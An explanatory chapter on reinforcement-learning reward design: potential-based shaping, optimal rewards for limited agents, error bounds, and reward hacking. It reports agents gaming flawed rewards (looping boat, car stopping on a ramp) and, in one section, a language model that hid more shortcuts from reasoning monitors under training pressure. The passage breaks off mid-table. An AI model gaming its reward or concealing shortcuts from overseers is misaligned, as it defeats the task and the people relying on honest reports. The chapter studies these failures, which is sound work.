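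Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces a riding problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the move from the fourth position to the goal gives 100. Without discounting, a direct ride from the first position returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If the designer adds 3 for each move forward along the row, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the rider gains 1 each time it goes forward and back.

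### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains potential when it reaches a better state and loses it when it leaves. Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions, and 9 to the goal. With no discounting, a move forward gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, as before, but a move back now gives −1 − 3 = −4.

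| Route | Original reward | With the bonus for moving forward | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Forward and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Forward and back ten times, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential adds 9 to every route, so the direct ride is still the best. The bonus adds more the longer the rider dawdles.

The same thing happens on any route because the extra rewards cancel. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, they add up to

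(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel in a telescoping sum. The total over T moves is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent can't influence because the starting state is set before the agent acts.

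Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the original reward function was aligned, so is the shaped one, even by Knox's stricter standard of ordering gambles correctly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the argument also holds for agents that see only part of their environment, since the sum telescopes on every trajectory. They add that, according to the 1999 result, no other kind of extra reward can guarantee this when the designer doesn't know the environment's rules and rewards.

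The discount factor in the formula is easy to forget. Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials of 0 and 3, and γ is 0.9. If the designer uses the plain difference in potential as the reward, moving forward adds 3 and moving back one step later subtracts 3, which is discounted to 2.7. The agent therefore gains 0.3 on every round trip. With the correct formula, moving forward adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the round trip gains nothing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the reward functions a language model wrote for its experiments don't include this correction, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

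### What happens at the end of an episode

If an episode can end in a state whose potential isn't zero, the agent keeps that potential. Suppose the delivery robot's potential rises as it approaches the recipient's office, and an empty battery ends the episode. If the battery runs out outside the office door and the potential there stays at 10, the robot earns a bonus for getting close without delivering anything. Setting the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode removes this bonus. Klassen's potential of 9 at the goal is harmless only because every route in the example ends at the same goal and rewards aren't discounted.

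Researchers disagree about how to set the potential when the training software cuts an episode off at a time limit. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set it to zero at the cutoff too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential, since the task itself hasn't ended. With their limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the leftover shaping term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

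Requiring the potential to be zero when an episode ends can also reward a step that ends it in failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid divided by a line of lava with one opening. One of their potentials was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Stepping into lava ends the episode and raises the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, this earns an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Lava is still a bad choice over the whole episode, because the extra rewards add up to the same total however it ends and only the goal earns the task's own reward. However, an agent that has never reached the goal hasn't learned this yet.

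### A head start in the estimates

Shaping affects learning through the agent's estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's starting estimates. With shaping, the agent moves its estimate for an action towards

reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × best estimate in s′

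Adding Φ(s) to both the estimate and its target gives

reward + γ × (best estimate in s′ + Φ(s′))

This is the ordinary target for an agent whose estimates are all higher by the potential of the state. Given the same experience, the two agents make the same updates. They also choose actions in the same way under nearly all exploration rules, because those rules depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, and the potential raises every estimate in a state by the same amount.

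The equivalence connects the two remedies for slow learning from a goal reward, which are adding a step penalty and starting the estimates at 1 instead of 0. Starting at 1 amounts to using a potential of 1 in every state except the goal, where the potential is 0. At γ = 0.95, an ordinary move then earns 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, and the move into the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This replaces the goal reward with a small step penalty and leaves the best policy unchanged.

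A poor potential can slow learning instead. Wiewiora warns that the search for a goal can take exponentially long if the agent's estimates start too low, and a badly chosen potential can make them start too low. Even an ideal potential may fail if it doesn't suit the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state in a 25 × 25 grid as its potential. Every correct move then earns 0 and every wrong move earns less, so trying each action once should be enough to identify the correct one.

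When the estimates started at 0, the agent quickly learned the route, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned it after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 keeps switching actions because each one it tries turns out worse than estimated. One that starts at −1 repeats the first wrong move it makes, because the small loss from that move is still better than −1.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that isn't an ending, so that the reward for ordinary moves matches the starting estimates. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, this produced the most reliable learning. In the grid with a penalty of 1 per step, the constant had to be −20, so any ending, including one caused by the time limit, brought a bonus of about 20. Some agents learned the route almost at once, but others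 kept returning to the square where time had once run out.

### Does shaping speed up learning?

The lava experiment tests how much the results depend on the choice of potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten agents with each kind of reward for 3 million steps, using PPO and a new random map for each episode. The agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. One group's potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another's used the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. A third group got a naive bonus each time the straight-line distance fell, with no penalty when it rose.

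| Extra reward | Average success during training | Success at the end | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 28.9% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |

None of the agents with the naive bonus learned the task, either here or in a version with a wall instead of lava. Stepping back and forth between two squares forever was worth about 2 after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. These agents died less often than the others because they didn't go far.

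The straight-line potential carried the same information in a safe form, but the agents did no better than with no extra reward. They also died in lava more than twice as often in the first 500,000 steps, as expected from the bonus for ending an episode. Agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. The shortest path leads through it, while the straight line often leads into the lava. The advantage of the shortest-path potential was barely significant in this test, but clearer when the researchers repeated it with a 5 × 5 view.

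With that smaller view, however, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the easier task with the wall, although all ten agents without shaping did. The failed agents went in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of negative potentials, which give a small bonus at every step, even for standing still. The bonus cancels out in the discounted return, but it can affect an algorithm that learns from short stretches of experience. When they shifted the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty, two of ten agents still failed, so the cause is unknown.

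These results come from only two small tasks and one algorithm, but they show that potentials with the same guarantee can help, do nothing or make matters worse. The researchers built the helpful potential by computing the shortest path from the full map, and anyone who knows the distance to the goal from every square has nearly solved the task already. Klassen makes the same point in general terms, noting that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

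### Potentials that programs build

Several recent methods build the potential automatically. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets it from a model that interprets images and text. The model's mistakes can't change the best policy, even if the potential changes during training, as long as the potential is zero whenever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko note that shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to adjusting the agent's starting value estimates.

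*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can still slow learning without limit by steering the agent away from useful states, and it leaves the question of whether its own language model helps to future work. In *RECREG* (2026), which trains agents to obey safety rules, an automatically generated potential made learning less stable, and the agent settled on a worse policy. With a second algorithm, the agent ended up with the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. A different scheme built on the same idea improved learning with both algorithms.

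A program can also use the agent's own value estimates as the potential, which requires no outside knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes one such method that sped up training on Atari games. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite experiments by Adamczyk and colleagues in which the method helped in some environments and hurt in others. The survey adds that the convergence proofs cover agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and don't by themselves extend to neural networks.

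The formula can also make an existing bonus harmless. Designers often encourage curiosity, for example by rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, but the agent may then keep exploring instead of doing its task. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert such bonuses into potential-based form in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. In two grid tasks, the conversion stopped agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

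### The best reward for a limited agent

Potential-based shaping assumes that the agent will eventually find the best policy, and many agents never do. Singh and colleagues therefore asked a different question in 2009: which reward function makes a particular agent do best by some outside standard? They had evolution in mind. Natural selection measures reproductive success, but animals learn from hunger, pain and curiosity. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applied the idea to a designer building a single agent:

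R* = the reward function R that maximises E[U(h)]

Here h is the history that results when the agent learns or plans with R in its environment, and the designer uses U to score that history by their own objective. E averages over chance in the environment and in the agent's choices. The agent tries to maximise R and never sees U.

If the search includes the designer's own reward, the best reward function in the search can't do worse than that reward. When the agent is limited, the best reward function can do much better by making up for what the agent lacks, as it did for the simulated bird that could not remember where it had searched. Sorg cites a human parallel from economists Samuelson and Swinkels. People fear snakes even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless. Since people are poor at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal, a general fear serves them better than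 judging each snake.

#### Too little time to learn

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows how a short lifetime changes the best reward. An agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. It can eat a worm on the spot, but to catch a fish it must carry a worm there without eating it. The designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. The agent uses Q-learning and takes a random action 10% of the time. Sorg let the agent's reward depend only on whether it had just eaten a fish, a worm or nothing, and searched for the best three reward values for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

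For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward led the agent to live on worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward led it to fish. The agent took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and about another 12,000 to overtake an agent that had eaten worms from the start.

The best reward values often contradicted the designer's preferences. When the agent had between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward was high for eating worms and strongly negative for eating fish. The agent had enough time to learn to fish but not enough to benefit from it, so the penalty kept it from trying. From 26,000 steps, the best reward was positive for fish and negative for worms, and the penalty for eating worms kept the agent from eating its bait.

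Sorg compared these agents with others that learned from the designer's own reward. To make the comparison fair, he added the constant that worked best to that reward, since a constant affects how Q-learning explores. The agents using the designer's reward took up fishing only if they had about 40,000 steps or more to live. For lifetimes of that length, the agents with the best reward were ahead by a roughly constant amount, worth about 450 fish.

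Singh and colleagues found a similar effect when the objective gives the agent nothing to learn from at first. Their agent spent 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which held food only during the second half. The best of 54,000 reward functions subtracted 0.05 for most hungry steps but only 0.01 when a box was half open. The agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so it could eat as soon as the food appeared. An agent that learned only from eating could not start learning until step 10,000.

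#### A wrong picture of the world

More time doesn't help an agent that can't represent its environment correctly. In Sorg's Dark Room, an agent has to fetch food from the far side of a grid, and the direct route passes through a room with two squares that look identical to it. The agent plans with a model learned from experience, in which the next position depends only on the position it sees. Because the two squares look the same, the model wrongly predicts that the agent can enter the room on one side and come out on the other in its next move, so the agent keeps going in and out on the same side.

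Sorg gave the agent a reward with three parts: eating, a bonus for actions it had rarely tried, and a penalty for being where its model made bad predictions. With the best weights, which were 0.267, 0.047 and −0.963, the agent learned to take the long way round. He then searched for the best weights again in Windy World, where a fan blows the agent back in a way that its model also can't represent. Finally, he swapped the two reward functions between the environments.

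| Agent's reward function | Dark Room, meals per 1,000 steps | Windy World, meals per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own: eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best found in the Dark Room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best found in Windy World | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best possible while avoiding the trap | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each reward function worked almost as well in the other world. The agent was the same in both, and the penalty addressed its weakness instead of marking particular squares. In both worlds, the agent could also get its food by going around the places it couldn't model. The penalty would presumably do harm if the only way to the food led through such a place.

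### Protecting the objective or improving the agent

Potential-based shaping could not have helped the agent in the Dark Room. That agent computes the best plan in its own mistaken model, and potential-based shaping leaves the best plan unchanged in any environment, including the one the model describes. To help this agent, the designer has to change which behaviour earns the most reward.

A potential has only a limited effect on an agent that plans a fixed number of moves ahead. Over d moves, the extra rewards add up to γ^dΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), so the potential acts as a score for the position at the end of the plan, like a chess program's evaluation of the board. Sorg compared such scores with rewards that the agent could collect anywhere along the plan, and the rewards did better in several tasks, including the board game Othello. Sorg concludes that even the best potential is not the best reward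 for some agents.

Solving the optimal reward problem gives a reward suited to limited training, but without the protection that potential-based shaping provides. Suppose a designer chooses the best reward for training the fishing agent for 25,000 steps, then keeps the agent for 50,000. The agent is still penalized heavily for eating fish, so further learning makes it better at avoiding them. If the designer had instead added a potential to their own reward, the agent might have learned slowly, but enough exploration would eventually have led it to eat fish. Designers can reduce the danger by returning to the real objective before training ends, as reward curricula do.

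Finding the best reward also takes a lot of computation, because the designer has to run the agent with each candidate and measure the result. This resembles the trial and error that produced overfitted reward functions in Booth and colleagues' study, but here the designer keeps the real objective separate and uses it to judge every candidate. The reward is deliberately fitted to one agent, so changing the agent's algorithm or lengthening its lifetime requires a new search.

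Some methods search for a reward while the agent learns. Sorg developed an algorithm that adjusts the reward throughout the agent's life, using an amount of computation proportional to the agent's own. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) extends the idea to task metrics that aren't a sum of step-by-step rewards. Its method alternates between fitting a reward function to the metric, using the agent's recent behaviour, and training the agent on that reward. In a driving simulator, it beat the winning entry of a 2020 competition.

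Both theories take the designer's objective as given, so neither can correct errors in it. *medR* (2026) raises this problem for agents that learn to recommend treatments from hospital records. These agents are usually rewarded according to whether the patient survives. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, so it can't make up for anything that reward omits. *medR* still uses potentials to measure a patient's changing health, but it deliberately gives up this guarantee by making them part of the objective.

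## What does an agent learn when the reward is wrong?

The harm from an error in the written reward depends partly on the size of the error and partly on how often the agent can return to where the reward is wrong.

### How much a small error can cost

Suppose the written reward never differs from the true one by more than ε at any step, and the agent finds the best policy under the written reward. The true return of that policy then falls short of the best possible true return by at most

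2ε / (1 − γ)

The proof uses a formula from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They write a policy's expected return as a sum over all states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by the policy's discounted visit count. This is the number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. In a task that never ends, the counts add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An error of at most ε per visit can therefore change a policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ). The bound follows in three steps:

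1. The learned policy's true return is at most ε/(1 − γ) below its written return.
2. Its written return is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, because no policy has a higher written return.
3. The truly best policy's written return is at most ε/(1 − γ) below its true return.

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20. A robot whose true reward is 1 at every step has a return of 100, so it could lose up to a fifth of that. If the robot instead receives 1 for each delivery and makes one every 20 steps, its return is only about 4.5, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it.

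The loss can be as large as the bound. Suppose a robot must choose one of two corridors to patrol forever. The first is truly worth 0.2 per step and the second 0, but the written reward is 0.1 in both. Each reward is wrong by only 0.1, yet the agent has no reason to prefer the first corridor. If it picks the second, it loses 0.2 × 100 = 20.

An error of the same size everywhere would do no harm in such a task, because it would raise or lower every policy's return equally. A reward that is too high in some places is dangerous because the agent can choose to go there more often. The delivery robot that waited forever at the recipient's door had one wrong number in its reward function, and that number applied to a place where the intended policy spends only about 1% of its steps. A designer who checks a reward function only against ordinary behaviour can therefore badly underestimate the effect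 of an error.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark.

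The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent scores highly on the written reward but fails to do what the designer intended. The score was a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the researchers wanted. It probably worked well enough for people, who hit targets on their way to the finish. More training would not have corrected the agent, because circling in the lagoon earned more points than completing the course normally. The error bound doesn't help here either, because the difference between rewarding targets and rewarding finishing is more than a slight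 inaccuracy.

### When stronger agents do worse

The boat race is a single anecdote. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem systematically by writing nine flawed reward functions on purpose. They distinguish three kinds of error, which they illustrate with traffic control:

- **Wrong weights.** The true objective combines short journeys with gentle acceleration, which reduces emissions. The written reward includes both but gives acceleration too little weight.
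- **Wrong concept.** The written reward measures congestion by the cars' average speed instead of their average journey time.
- **Wrong scope.** A city measures speeds only on its highways, so the agent can improve its score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments. In the first, the agent controls a few cars among human-like drivers. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak. In the third, it flies a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid. In the fourth, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each reward function, they trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured both the written reward and the true one.

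| Environment | Flaw in the written reward | Kind of error | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
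| COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. It fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights and in three of the four with wrong concepts. The researchers designed all nine cases themselves, and nine is too few to establish a general pattern.

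The clearest example is a car that has to join a highway from a ramp, where the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with large networks learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose ten cars are passing at 30 metres per second. If the eleventh stops on the ramp, the average speed of all eleven is 300/11 ≈ 27.3 metres per second. If it merges and everyone slows to 25, the average is 25. The reward is therefore higher when the eleventh car stays on the ramp, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

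In the COVID simulation, agents with large networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. Pan and colleagues counted the policy as a failure because the true reward also included the political damage from imposing rules while few people seem to be ill. In the insulin simulation, agents with larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more of the drug. Pan and colleagues calculated that this safer treatment cost more, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A patient who can afford it might well prefer that treatment. Whether an agent has hacked its reward therefore depends on whose objective counts as the true one, and people could reasonably disagree about that in these two cases.

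Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, the written reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information but tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, where the written reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks had done no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

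Checking that the written and true rewards rise and fall together can still miss these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 episodes for each agent they tested. It was positive in most cases, including some in which larger networks did worse. It was also lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, so a check on early behaviour would have made the reward function look better than it was.

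#### Newer models

Pan and colleagues kept each reward function fixed while they made the agent more capable. Language model developers can revise their rewards from one model to the next, so more capable models won't necessarily hack their rewards more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

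Such comparisons depend on detecting the cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on human inspectors or language models to do this, and that both can be unreliable. The causes of the cheating are also uncertain. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that discussion of this question has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

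Theory suggests that the same basic problem affects language models. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models reinforcement learning from human feedback as shifting output towards answers with a high learned reward. The shift improves the output if the learned reward matches true quality, but can amplify the reward's errors if it doesn't.

### What happens to things the reward leaves out

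In several of these failures, the reward left something out, such as political cost. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions any such omission eventually does harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so the robot can eventually increase the rewarded ones only by taking resources from the others.

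A version with two attributes shows how this works. The delivery robot shares a lift with the people in the building. Its owner values each delivery at 1 and also values her colleagues' convenience, which is worth 100 a day when the robot stays out of the lift. The first few trips fit into quiet moments, but later ones make people wait. If the robot makes D deliveries, the colleagues' convenience is

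C = 100 − D²/20

and the total value of the day to the owner is D + C. The robot's reward counts only deliveries.

| Deliveries (written reward) | Colleagues' convenience | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 95 | 105 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 60 | −80 | −20 |

The reward function works well up to ten deliveries, because each extra trip adds more value than it takes away. At 20 deliveries the owner is no better off than without a robot, and beyond that she is worse off. The written reward rises all the way down the table, so the harm can't be detected from the reward alone.

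How far the value falls depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. If convenience can't fall below zero, say because people give up on the lift and take the stairs, the robot stops at about 45 deliveries, and the total value is also about 45. If convenience can fall to −80, the robot continues to 60 deliveries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

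Their main theorem goes further: for any level of value, however low, the robot eventually pushes the world below it. This requires the following conditions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any attribute uses up some of the limited resources.
- The reward stays the same, covers only some of the attributes, and rises with each one it covers.
- The robot keeps going until its reward is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.
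- Extremes are bad. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of value.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The fourth condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before, or causes a larger loss. In the lift example, the loss to the colleagues is about 1 for the tenth delivery and about 4 for the fortieth.

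Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an example based on a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. These compete for users' limited attention and for space on the page. The reward can include any two of the four. With every pair, the total value eventually fell below its starting level.

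The theorem doesn't depend on how the robot optimises, so a better algorithm can't avoid the problem. But the theorem describes where the process ends, not how soon it becomes harmful. It also assumes the robot can bring about any state of the world that its resources allow. A real delivery robot might run out of parcels long before its behaviour became a problem for the people working alongside it.

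### Which reward functions can be hacked

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on competition for resources and prolonged optimisation. Skalse and colleagues asked more generally whether improving the written reward could ever make the true reward worse. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

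One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers in the table are the values of cleaning the three rooms, in that order.

| True reward | Written reward | Hackable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
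| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone |

Leaving out one room is harmless here, but leaving out two is not. Treating the rooms as equally important is harmless unless the kitchen matters more than the other two combined. The harmful simplifications in the second and fourth rows look like the same kinds as the harmless ones in the first and third, so a designer could easily make a harmful one without noticing.

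The safe pairs are safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also act at random, the pair in the third row becomes hackable too. For example, the robot could always clean the attic and clean the bedroom one day in ten. Its average written reward would then be 1.1, more than the 1 it would get for cleaning only the kitchen, but its average true reward would be 1.15 instead of 2.

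Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that, in every environment, if the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them treats all policies as equally good. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of its visit counts. If the written reward trades one thing against another at a slightly different rate from the true reward, some small change to the policy will raise one return and lower the other. Considering only policies that score well on the written reward doesn't prevent this. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable pair always exists.

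By this standard, nearly every written reward is hackable, including those that work well in practice. A single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, but they chose it because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking, which compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The definition applies only if the written reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the written reward gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse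 and colleagues'.

In the lift example, going from 10 deliveries to 15 raises the written reward but lowers the total value from 105 to 103.75, so the pair is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. If the base policy is to make five deliveries, which also gives a value of 103.75, the robot's behaviour counts as reward hacking under the second definition only if it makes more than 15. Under that definition, a loss of value doesn't count if people are still at least as well off as under the base policy, while the first definition covers any change that raises the written reward and lowers the total value.

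### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

Training can also change what a model reveals about its behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often read it to check whether the model is cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

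If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Most of the change would therefore have been new shortcuts that the model didn't mention, although anyone who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

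If training discourages a model from mentioning shortcuts, the model can stop using them or just stop mentioning them, which is a much smaller change.

The run wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. In a similar Google run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, though two runs can't show how large the effect would usually be.

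### When an imperfect reward does little harm

OpenAI remarks in its account of the boat race that imperfect proxies often work well. The error bound gives one reason. If the best policy's true return is more than 2ε/(1 − γ) above that of every other policy, an agent that fully optimises the written reward must still choose it, because any other choice would lose more true return than the bound allows. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, a lead of more than 0.2 is enough. This argument applies when the agent chooses from a limited set of policies. If the agent can make arbitrarily small adjustments, some other policy will always be nearly as good as the best one, so no policy has such a lead, but choosing the nearly-as-good policy sacrifices very little true return.

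A reward for the wrong goal can still teach the right skill. In one of the Riverraid tests, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the game awards points for destroying enemies. Agents with larger networks generally shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more points because the game also rewards passing checkpoints. However, some agents earned the reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe and had nothing to shoot.

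In some of Pan and colleagues' other tests, the written and true rewards were highly correlated, and the agents did not hack their rewards. The correlation has to hold for the behaviour the agent eventually learns, which a designer can't observe in advance.

Omissions do less harm when something other than the reward protects what the designer left out. Suppose the building manager bars the robot from the lift whenever the colleagues' convenience falls to 90. The robot then stops at about 14 deliveries, and the total value is 104, close to the best possible 105. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can't change the omitted attributes at all, a reward based on the true value of the remaining ones is completely safe, because every gain in the written reward is an equal gain in true value. They add that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a long and partly unknown list of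 things.

They also prove that an incomplete reward can be safe for a while. It must cover the attributes that currently matter most, measured by the value the person gains per unit of resources. The robot must also not waste resources, or it could ruin an omitted attribute for almost no gain in the others. Under these conditions, small changes that raise the written reward also raise the true value. For the delivery robot, this holds up to ten deliveries a day. At that point, another trip inconveniences the colleagues as much as it helps the owner, and the same reward function begins to do harm.

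## Which methods find or reduce designers' mistakes?

An agent that follows its written reward literally acts on every mistake in it. The delivery robot kept using the lift while its owner's colleagues waited, because its reward left out their convenience. Researchers have responded by programming agents to treat the written reward as possibly wrong, by giving designers ways to test it before training, and by having language models write it. Each approach still needs input from people, but not a finished set of weights.

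### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, and the robot behaves well wherever she tests it. But her reward function has no penalty for lava, so when the robot comes to a patch of it, it drives straight through.

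A reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests. Her leaving it out is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Inverse reward design turns this observation into a calculation. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if the resulting behaviour in the training environment is good by her true standards:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

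The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the true value, on average, of what the robot does in training when it follows the written reward. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing, and at β = 0 she chooses at random. Dividing by the same quantity summed over every reward function she could have written gives a probability. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the written reward to the true one:

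P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose the training map has a short route over grass and a longer one over dirt. The robot takes the dirt route only if the designer writes a penalty for grass. The table shows how likely she is to write that penalty under four possible true rewards.

| What she truly wants | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance she writes the penalty, β = 1 |
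|---|---|---|---|
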